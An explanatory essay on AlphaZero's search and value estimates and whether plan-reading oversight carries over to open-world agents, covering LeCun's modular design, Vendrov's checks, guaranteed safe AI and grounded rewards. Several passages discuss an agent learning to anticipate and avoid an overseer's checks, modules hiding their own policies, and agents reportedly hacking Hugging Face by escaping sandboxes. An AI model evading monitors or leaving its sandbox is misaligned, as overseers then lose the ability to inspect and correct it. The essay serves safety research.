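# Fixed game objectives and learned open-world values: how far oversight lessons from chess and Go carry over

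## How AlphaZero searches, and what its value network estimates

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, published it in 2017. Before each move, it looks ahead through hundreds or thousands of possible continuations, gives the positions it reaches a numerical score, and plays the move that looks best after this search. Such programs interest AI safety researchers because a person can read a record of which lines of play the program examined and how it scored them. Some researchers hope to oversee more general AI agents in the same way, by reading their plans before the agents carry them out. How well this would work depends a good deal on what the scores mean. In chess, the rules give them an exact meaning, but no such rules define the scores of an agent that answers letters or runs a laboratory.

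Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero from random play and gave it no knowledge of any game beyond the rules. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reported longer matches, including 1,000 chess games against the champion program Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero used the same design for all three games but needed a separate training run for each. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well.

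Looking ahead is hard because the number of possible continuations grows so fast. Eric Jang, a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo as a personal project, gave rough estimates for Go in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*. A player has up to 361 moves to choose from and a game can last 300 moves, so a complete tree of continuations would have something like 361 to the power of 300 branches. The tree is too wide and too deep to search in full, and AlphaZero uses one neural network to deal with both problems.

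### The network and the search tree

The network takes a position and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The output $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for each move, and $p_a$ is the probability of move $a$. The output $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The part of the network that produces $\mathbf{p}$, called the policy network, narrows the search tree by proposing a few moves to examine. The part that produces $v$, called the value network, makes the tree shallower because the program can score a position without playing the game to the end.

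The program combines the two outputs through Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a search tree step by step and spends more visits on moves that have looked good so far. Every position in the tree is a node, and every move leading out of it is an edge. Each edge carries four numbers:

- $P(s,a)$, the probability the policy network gave to move $a$ in position $s$
- $N(s,a)$, how many times the search has gone through that move
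- $W(s,a)$, the sum of all the scores found beyond it
- $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$, the average of those scores

One pass through the tree is called a simulation. It begins at the current position and runs as follows.

1. Selection. At each node the program picks one move by a fixed rule (given below) and follows it, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Expansion and evaluation. It runs that position through the network once. The probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ go onto the new edges, and $v$ becomes the position's score. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the score and the network has no part in it.
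3. Backup. The program walks back up the path to the start. On every edge it adds one to $N$, adds the new score to $W$, and recomputes $Q$.

The players alternate, and a position that is good for one is bad for the other, so the search must flip the score's sign at each turn as it passes the score back up the tree. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains this detail, which is easy to miss in the formulas.

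The selection rule is the centre of the algorithm. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's immediate predecessor AlphaGo Zero, use a rule that amounts to the following. Each move $a$ open to the player in position $s$ gets a priority:

$$\text{priority}(a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{c_{\text{puct}}\,\sqrt{n}}{1 + N(s,a)} \cdot P(s,a)$$

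Here $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from $s$. The program follows the move with the highest priority. The first term is the move's average score so far, and the second is a bonus that favors moves the search has rarely visited. The bonus grows with the square root of $n$ as the search goes on, but its denominator grows only when the search visits move $a$. The bonus is also proportional to $P(s,a)$, so a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely may get no visits for a long time. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average score.

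This rule descends from UCB1, a formula designed to guarantee a limit on how much a gambler loses while finding out which of several slot machines pays best. AlphaZero's bonus departs from that derivation by replacing the logarithm of the visit count with the count itself. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes this change as a heuristic departure from the principled rule. In the version that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* uses, the constant starts at 2.5 and rises with the logarithm of the visits. The rise is negligible after 800 visits, at about 0.04, but reaches about 3.9 after a million.

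When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average score. This is because an average over three visits can be a fluke, and the selection rule sends many visits only to moves that keep scoring well. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move.

### A small example

Suppose a program has two sensible moves, A and B. For simplicity, scores run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), always from the perspective of the player who is choosing. The search has looked at each move once, and the network scored the position after A at 0.70 and the position after B at 0.60. Without further search, the program would play A.

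Suppose the policy network gives both moves a probability of 0.5 and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 2. Each move's bonus is then the square root of the total visits, divided by one plus that move's visits. The next four simulations go like this.

| Visits so far to A, B | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Move visited next | Score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.70 + 0.71 = 1.41 | 0.60 + 0.71 = 1.31 | A | 0.20 |
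| 2, 1 | 0.45 + 0.58 = 1.03 | 0.60 + 0.87 = 1.47 | B | 0.55 |
| 2, 2 | 0.45 + 0.67 = 1.12 | 0.575 + 0.67 = 1.24 | B | 0.55 |
| 2, 3 | 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 | 0.57 + 0.56 = 1.13 | A | 0.20 |

Both positions under A score 0.20, perhaps because the opponent has a strong reply that the network's score for the position one move earlier did not reflect. Both positions under B score 0.55. After three visits each, the average for A is (0.70 + 0.20 + 0.20)/3, or 0.37, and the average for B is (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3, or 0.57, so the choice switches from A to B. If positions under B keep scoring 0.55, the next two visits also go to B, which then leads by five visits to three.

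The first score of 0.70 still counts in A's average, which is why A stands at 0.37 and not at 0.20. Older chess programs such as Stockfish instead use minimax, in which each side takes its best option at every step, so one good reply by the opponent is enough to lower a move's score at once. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's odd errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the top. The averages don't show which scores were right, though. If 0.70 had been accurate and the two scores of 0.20 wrong, the same four simulations would have led the program to reject a good move.

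In practice, search makes play much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four.

### How the network learns

AlphaZero trains on games against itself. It plays both sides, searching before every move, until the game ends. The program then scores the final position by the rules: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. This result, $z$, becomes a label for every position in that game, seen from the side of the player to move. Each position also carries a second label, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

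$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the result $z$ and the network's forecast $v$. The second compares the two sets of move probabilities, where $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ is the sum of each $\pi_a$ times the logarithm of $p_a$. If the search gave 80% of its visits to one move and 20% to another, and the network gave them 50% each, this term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant $c$ (unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$), and it discourages the network from memorising its data.

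The policy network learns to imitate the search, and the value network learns to predict the games' results. The improved networks then guide the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips.

A game of eighty moves yields eighty search distributions as training labels but only one result, and *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that this scarcity of results can slow the training of the value estimate and of everything that depends on it. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that search is not guaranteed to improve on the bare policy network, but does so when the value estimates are sound. He explained that if both sides always resign lost games early, the training data stop containing finished endgames, the network forgets how to score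 them, and the search spreads the bad scores up the tree. The AlphaGo Zero team guarded against a related problem, resigning games the program could still have won. They turned resignation off in 10% of the self-play games and played these to the end, which let them measure such mistakes and keep them below 5%.

### What the value estimate means

The value network estimates the expected result of a game in which AlphaZero plays both sides from the current position, at the strength and with the habits it had during training. Training minimises a squared error, which drives the forecast $v$ towards an average. Suppose the program reaches some kind of position ten times in self-play, then wins six of the games, draws two and loses two. The best forecast is (6 − 2)/10, or +0.4, which is 0.70 on the scale of the example above. So $v$ is narrower than a measure of how good the position really is,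 because it depends on how AlphaZero played in training. In chess, it used 800 simulations, or about 40 milliseconds, for each move, with some deliberate randomness to keep the games varied.

A position's value under perfect play is a different quantity from the network's forecast. Chess, Go and shogi have no dice or hidden cards, so with perfect play on both sides every position has one fixed result: a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1), never a value such as 0.70. Many players believe that chess is a draw from the opening position, and if they are right, that position's perfect-play value is exactly 0, whatever the results of AlphaZero's self-play games. A position can also be a theoretical draw with a defence so hard to find that the defending copy of AlphaZero nearly always loses, and then the correct forecast for the attacker is close to +1. People know the perfect-play result only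 in special cases, such as the chess endings with few pieces that endgame tablebases have solved.

For the AlphaGo Zero paper, the team also trained a second network of identical design on games between human players. The self-taught program soon beat the one trained on human games, but the human-trained network was better at predicting who won games between human professionals. This is roughly what we would expect if a value network predicts results under the kind of play it was trained on, although the difference in training positions may also explain some of it.

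### Four things that a game ties together

Four separate things lie behind a move by AlphaZero, and in conversation about game programs they easily merge into one.

The objective is what the designers want, which here is for the program to win at chess, shogi or Go. The reward function assigns −1, 0 or +1 at the end of each training game. The value function estimates the long-run reward to expect from a situation. In AlphaZero, it is the network's output $v$, which the search refines into the averages $Q$. The plan is the move the program picks, together with the replies and counter-replies that the search visited most.

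In a board game, the objective, the reward function, the long-run reward and the plan are so closely related that the differences seem pedantic. The rules define winning, and a few lines of code can apply them to a final position, so the reward function matches the objective almost exactly. Because the reward comes only at the end, the long-run reward is the result of the game. The plan is then whatever has the best forecast result.

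Even in these games, the reward function used in training departed slightly from the objective. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp–Taylor rules of Go but scored its tournament games under Chinese rules. They used Tromp–Taylor in training because people end a game of Go by agreeing which stones cannot be saved, and a computer needs a rule that works without agreement. Under Tromp–Taylor, as Jang explained, a hopelessly surrounded group still earns points for its owner until it is captured. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's programmers cut off very long self-play games and recorded them as draws, though the rules of chess do not. These departures did little harm, since everyone involved could say exactly what they were and AlphaZero went on to win its matches under tournament conditions.

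Outside games the gaps are wider. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) contrasts AlphaZero's scoring with what a self-driving car would need: prompt delivery, obedience to every law, and a proper weight on human life in uncertain conditions. Nobody has reduced those requirements to a few lines of code. The article also describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew in less than a day. According to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, Tay's goal was to engage people, and racist insults turned out to engage them best. The reward worked as written, but it poorly described what Microsoft wanted.

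### What a person can read

Much of AlphaZero's decision can be inspected. Anyone with access to the program can print the search tree, including the positions examined, the moves between them, the visit counts, the average scores, and the probabilities that the policy network assigned. Silver and colleagues published part of the tree for one position from a game against Stockfish. They drew the ten most visited positions after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. Each position is a circle containing an estimated value from 0 to 100, with a thicker border for more visits. The drawings let readers follow how the search shifted before AlphaZero, which had examined a pawn move to c6, finally played a pawn to d5.

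AlphaZero's search tree shows a score for each position but not the reasons for it. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored a quiet position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A chess player who doubted a score could look up how much of it came from king safety. AlphaZero's score comes from a neural network with many layers, and no term in it is labelled king safety or anything else. A person can test the score by searching further or playing the position out. This gives evidence of whether the score is right but doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

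### The board-game analogy

The simplest version of the board-game analogy starts with AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching and leaves a record of the search that a person can read before it moves. According to the analogy, if engineers build other agents that choose actions by searching, people can read those records too and stop a bad plan before the agent acts on it.

Open-world agents, such as a household robot or a program that handles a company's correspondence, act where no rulebook lists the possible actions, the end states or the score. This definition quite closely follows what AlphaGo Zero's designers had to supply by hand: the legal moves in each position, the rules for working out what a move leads to, the test for when a game is over, and the method of scoring it. An open-world agent needs a substitute for each.

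The substitute for known consequences of actions is a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what its actions will lead to. Game programs can learn this part too, and MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches without using the rules. But learning a world model for a board is much easier than learning one for a city street. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that there is "a huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned one, especially when the environment is complex. A common substitute for the score is a reward model, a network that stands in for a reward function nobody can write down. People compare or grade examples of an agent's work, and the network learns to predict their judgments.

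An agent that handles customer complaints might plan by searching a tree of three draft replies, with the customer's likely response to each and a score for every branch, such as 0.81 for a refund, 0.64 for an apology and 0.58 for referral to a manager. A supervisor can read this tree just as a chess player can read AlphaZero's. In chess, 0.81 would be a forecast of a result that the rules define and both players will see at the end of the game, but here it is a forecast of the score a reward model will give, and that model is itself a guess at what people would approve of. The tree does not include the company's objective, which is to treat customers fairly at a reasonable cost.

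## The case for agents whose planning can be read

The supervisor in the complaints example can read the agent's plans but can't check the scores. A supporter of the board-game analogy can answer that engineers could have built the agent with separate parts for predicting what will happen, scoring those predictions and searching for actions, and could have written the most important scoring rules by hand. A person could then check each plan against those rules.

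Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, designed an agent along these lines while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that describes the design but no working system. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, because trial and error in the physical world is slow and dangerous. A self-driving system may need thousands of attempts to learn that it will skid if it takes a bend too fast, whereas a person who understands some physics can predict the skid and slow down.

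### LeCun's modules

The most complex module is the world model, which predicts the next state from an estimate of the current state and a proposed action. Its predictions are lists of numbers meant to keep only what the task needs, rather than every pixel of a camera image. The model should also be able to predict more than one future. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver who slows at an intersection in case another car ignores the stop sign.

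The intrinsic cost scores how bad a state is, so lower is better. Engineers write it by hand, and LeCun insists that neither training nor anything else may alter it, since otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift. For a robot, it might penalize too much force on the joints, dangerous heat or a low battery, and LeCun would add social terms, such as one that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent. The intrinsic cost does the job that the rules do in chess, except that somebody still has to invent its terms. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks nobody yet knows how to do this.

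The trainable critic is a neural network that predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow from a state. The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, and it can set subgoals by changing the weights of the cost terms. LeCun wants to limit the configurator's influence over the intrinsic cost to such simple changes, because anything more elaborate might make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

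### Planning as a search for the lowest total cost

The agent plans by looking for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost. Let $s_0$ be the current state and $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$ a proposed sequence of $T$ actions. The world model, written $\mathrm{Pred}$, works out the states one after another, and the cost module adds up their scores:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t), \qquad F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

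The cost of a single state is a weighted sum of hand-written terms $IC_i$ and learned terms $TC_j$, with weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ that the configurator sets:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The actor starts with a sequence of actions, computes $F$, and changes the actions to reduce it. If the modules are smooth enough, it can calculate how a small change to each action would affect $F$. Otherwise it can use methods such as Monte Carlo tree search. When it has found a sequence with a low $F$, the agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's main change is to learn the world model and part of the cost function.

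A safety guardrail is one of the $IC_i$ terms, which are summed over every predicted state. It therefore scores each step of the plan, whereas AlphaZero gets a score from the rules only when a game ends.

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot soup to the table, and a child is playing beside the shortest route. The task cost is the number of steps remaining, and the guardrail adds 5 whenever the world model predicts hot liquid within a child's reach. Ignoring the critic, the two plans compare as follows.

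| Predicted state | Short route: task + guardrail | Long route: task + guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 5 | 2 + 0 |
| 3 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 4 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

Without the guardrail, the robot would take the short route, because its total of 3 is lower than the long route's 6. With the guardrail, it takes the long route. But if the engineers had set the penalty at 2, the short route's total would have been 5 and the robot would have walked past the child. When a guardrail is only a penalty added to the total, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Engineers can avoid this by discarding any sequence of actions that breaks a guardrail, whatever its total. Neither method helps if the world model wrongly predicts that the child will have moved away, because the short route then doesn't appear to break the guardrail.

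### Checking the plan before it runs

Ivan Vendrov's essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, posted soon after LeCun's paper, explains what such a design would mean for oversight. The agent picks an action because it predicts that the action leads to a particular low-cost state. An overseer can therefore decode the states that the world model predicts for the chosen sequence of actions and stop the agent before it acts if any of them is catastrophic. In the soup example, an overseer who sees the hot bowl beside the child in the second state can reject the plan even if the guardrail's penalty was too small.

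This is probably the best argument for the analogy, because the overseer doesn't need a correct objective. They only need to recognise a terrible outcome, which is much easier than ranking all the acceptable ones. Vendrov concedes that a very capable agent could learn to anticipate and avoid the checks, but he thinks the transparent structure gives the defender a big advantage.

How well people can read an agent's plans depends on whether they can decode the states it predicts. AlphaZero's search tree contains chess positions, which the rules generate exactly and any player can set up on a board, whereas a predicted state in LeCun's design is a list of numbers whose meaning the network settled in training. Vendrov expects researchers to decode these states by tracing the network's features and the connections between them. Readers who commented on his essay were less hopeful, and one asked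 how anyone could reliably identify what represents a human being in a world model that might keep changing. LeCun's design also discards detail on purpose, and if training has discarded something that matters for safety, no decoder can recover it.

There may also be too many futures to read. LeCun notes that if each step can turn out in $k$ ways, then $t$ steps give $k^t$ possible futures, so ten outcomes at each of six steps make a million. He proposes searching some branches and pruning the rest, as game programs do, so the overseer sees only some of the possible futures. And because the agent plans afresh after every action or two, a person or a program has to check each new plan.

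Vendrov expected such checks to become expensive. He applied a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much. He thought safety would depend mostly on how much power the people deploying the agent give it, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they check its plans. He compared the work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers understand the separate components fairly well but must keep testing how they interact.

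### Whether the modules stay separate

Vendrov also doubted that the modules would stay separate. If engineers train the whole agent together, he wrote, the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies, and an overseer who reads the predicted states would miss them.

During planning, the program changes the actions and leaves the world model as it is. But LeCun's modules are connected so that the cost can also guide learning in the other modules, including the world model. If training adjusts the world model to lower the predicted cost, it can do so by making the predictions more optimistic. The simplest protection is to train the world model only on the difference between what it predicted and what then happened, and LeCun describes this kind of training.

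Vendrov corrected his essay after a reader pointed out that the paper never directly says the whole agent trains together. He still expected some phase of joint training, because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules. Another commenter was moderately optimistic that engineers could tailor each part so narrowly that a world model remains only a world model. Replying to a related point, someone else argued that every module has to optimise something to do its job. Nobody had built the system, and only experiments on a trained agent could settle these arguments.

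### The critic is a learned value function

Even if the modules do stay separate, one of them is hard to read by design. The critic takes a state $s_\tau$ from the agent's memory, along with the intrinsic cost that the memory records for a later time $\tau + \delta$, and training reduces the gap between the two:

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

The loss used to train LeCun's critic has the same form as the term $(z - v)^2$ in AlphaZero's training. The critic is a value function with the sign reversed, since it predicts future cost, while AlphaZero predicts the result of a game. Its labels are less reliable than the results of finished games because the memory in LeCun's design can also hold states that the world model only imagined, so the world model's prediction errors can get into the critic's training. LeCun also suggests that a critic could learn by watching experts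 and inferring what they are trying to achieve, in which case it would do much the same job as a reward model.

Engineers can't leave the critic out. Running the world model takes a lot of computation, so a plan covers a limited number of steps, and the critic has to account for what comes afterwards. Suppose the soup robot plans thirty seconds ahead and leaves a gas ring burning. Every state it predicts looks fine. Only the critic's score could reflect a fire an hour later, and that score is a number from a neural network, with no explanation.

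Some actions wouldn't come with a plan. Full planning takes up all the agent's resources and allows only one complex task at a time, so LeCun proposes a second mode in which a policy network acts directly on what the agent perceives. The network learns to copy the results of earlier planning, then runs without using the world model or the cost. An overseer therefore has no predicted states to inspect, and no guardrail scores the action before the agent takes it. AlphaZero playing without search would be a close parallel.

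### Guaranteed safe AI

One way to deal with an opaque evaluator is to make a safety argument that doesn't depend on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

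The system that chooses the actions can remain a black box. People need to understand the world model and the specification, but a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Vendrov's proposal, by contrast, the overseer reads the agent's own predictions.

The specification also differs from LeCun's cost in that a system must be able to satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this so that the system has nothing to gain by going further. An agent that minimises a cost has a reason to keep lowering it, and a cost that reflects what people want in ordinary conditions may stop reflecting it as the agent does so.

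The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the paper includes a simple calculation of how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for $n$ steps, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand steps, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

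People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a range of things a person might do, without guessing which are likely, and that the verifier should prove that the plan is safe for all of them. For the soup robot, a plan would pass only if the bowl stayed out of the child's reach wherever the child could get to in that time, which is a stronger test than checking one predicted future.

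The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1 of 5, and LeCun's learned world model seems to belong there, at least until someone can decode it. Causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Automated attempts to provoke failures are at level 4, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

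In one of the paper's worked examples, a self-driving car's specification is a rulebook that ranks rules by priority, and its world model covers a set of driving scenarios. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over with a smaller core of safety rules. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Some specifications would use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define, so the system would again depend on a learned evaluator.

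Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the existence of an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. That seems right, but a model good enough for an AI to plan with might still be too complicated for human experts to audit.

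### What exists in 2026

Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The programme has £59 million in funding and has been running since mid-2024.

In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped its plan to pay a team to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of those capabilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and writes that timely international agreement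 on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. It is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. The programme has therefore moved towards software, where a specification is often easier to write than for a household robot or a chatbot.

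LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, where he can build his own design. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and says its world models let agents plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun contrasted safety by design with the fine-tuning developers use on large language models.

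LeCun also regards recent failures of AI agents as ordinary engineering mistakes. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. Engineers building a planner with guardrails would have needed the same foresight, because they would have had to write a cost term for leaving the sandbox and make sure the world model could predict when the agent would leave.

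The published research is mostly about prediction and planning. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed current world models to be brittle. In October, French Tech Journal (2026), which tracks the company's research, described RoboJEPA, a project that enlarged such models to 8 billion parameters for several kinds of robot and claimed that planning improves predictably with computing power. Another paper explained why a model that only predicts the next step fails at controlling robots. Better predictions would make Vendrov's check more useful, since an overseer can stop only a catastrophe that the world model predicts. Whether the guardrails hold and whether a person can decode the predicted states are separate questions, and AMI Labs' home page describes no test of either.

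## The case for rewards measured in the environment

LeCun's design relies on engineers to write down what makes a state bad. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero team, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and co-author of a leading reinforcement learning textbook, would instead base most of the score on measurements of the world.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton describe how reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, poker, StarCraft II and data-centre cooling, always with a simulator and a clear reward. But these agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. Large language models avoided this obstacle by learning from human text and ratings, and most researchers switched to them. Silver and Sutton think that in switching, the field gave up agents' ability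 to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies in chess and Go that nobody had taught it.

### Judging an action by its consequences

When developers train a language model on human ratings, a rater judges each answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. For example, a doctor might approve a health agent's advice without learning whether the patient got better. Silver and Sutton mainly object that an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

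In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026), the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn recalls the famous move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be key to AlphaGo's victory. If human raters had rewarded AlphaGo move by move, they might well have trained it not to play such moves.

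Silver and Sutton instead propose grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent acts. A language tutor could earn reward from a student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could earn it from measurements of tensile strength. Other possible signals in the chapter include cost, error rates, crop yields, profit, energy consumption and "likes".

People can supply grounded rewards too. A user who bakes a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe and guesses that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton compare learning from such feedback to the way a dog learns, entirely from experience, even though much of that experience involves people.

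With grounded rewards, the complaints agent's score of 0.81 for a refund could be a forecast of the chance that the customer will stay for a year, rather than of a reward model's verdict. The supervisor would still have to wait a year to check the forecast, but after a few hundred complaints could see whether about 81% of customers who got replies scored around 0.81 had stayed.

Rewards measured in the environment are the best reason to think that an open-world agent could have something like a game's score. The result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves, and it arrives after the moves have had their effect. The same is at least roughly true of a blood pressure reading or an exam mark. But the rules of chess also guarantee that the result is what the players want, and nothing guarantees that for these measurements.

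Silver and Sutton's most impressive example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This shows how far an agent can go beyond its human examples when the environment determines whether it succeeded. But the program accepts or rejects each proof by fixed rules, so AlphaProof's task is closer to chess than to a health agent's.

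### A reward function that the user can steer

An agent that maximised one measurement might become very capable because, as Silver and Sutton suggest, even a simple goal could demand a wide range of skills if pursued well enough in a complicated world. But they accept that such an agent would be hard to steer towards what a particular user wants, and they sketch one way to deal with this.

The reward function would be a neural network that takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and observations of the environment, and outputs a single number. If the user asked for help with Spanish, the number might be an exam result. The network would determine which measurements matter for the user's goal and how to combine them.

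The user's satisfaction then serves to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton call the whole arrangement bi-level optimisation, and describe it in words. In symbols, let $x_t$ be the measurements at time $t$, $g$ the goal the user has stated, and $R_\phi$ the reward function, whose adjustable parameters are $\phi$. The lower level looks for the policy $\pi$, or way of choosing actions, that collects the most reward on average:

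$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_\phi(x_t, g) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

The upper level looks for the reward function whose resulting policy pleases the user most, where $h_t$ is the user's feedback at time $t$:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t h_t \,\Big|\, \pi_\phi\Big]$$

AlphaZero needs only the lower level, since the rules of the game fix the reward function and nobody has to learn it.

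Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback at the upper level can direct a large amount of learning at the lower one. In a footnote, they add that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's real overall reward, and the reward built from measurements as a means of maximising it. On that reading, human judgement is still the final standard, but people judge after they have lived with the results, which is an improvement over ordinary human ratings.

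### The fitness example

Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who says "improve my fitness". The reward function might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, all of which a smartwatch can measure.

Suppose the reward function initially gives one point for each extra thousand steps a day, each drop of one beat per minute in resting heart rate, and each extra half hour of sleep. The agent considers three programmes, and we assume for simplicity that it correctly forecasts the measurements after eight weeks.

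| Programme | Extra steps (thousands) | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep (half hours) | Original score | Steps count half | Heart rate counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long daily walks | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Running with rest days | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Hard sprints every day | 1 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 5.5 | 12 |

At the lower level, the agent recommends the long walks because they have the highest original score. The user follows the advice, and the watch's readings match all the forecasts. But the user is unhappy, because two hours of walking a day leave no time for anything else. The agent succeeded by the measure it was given, so the fault must lie in the measure, and only the user's feedback can reveal that fault.

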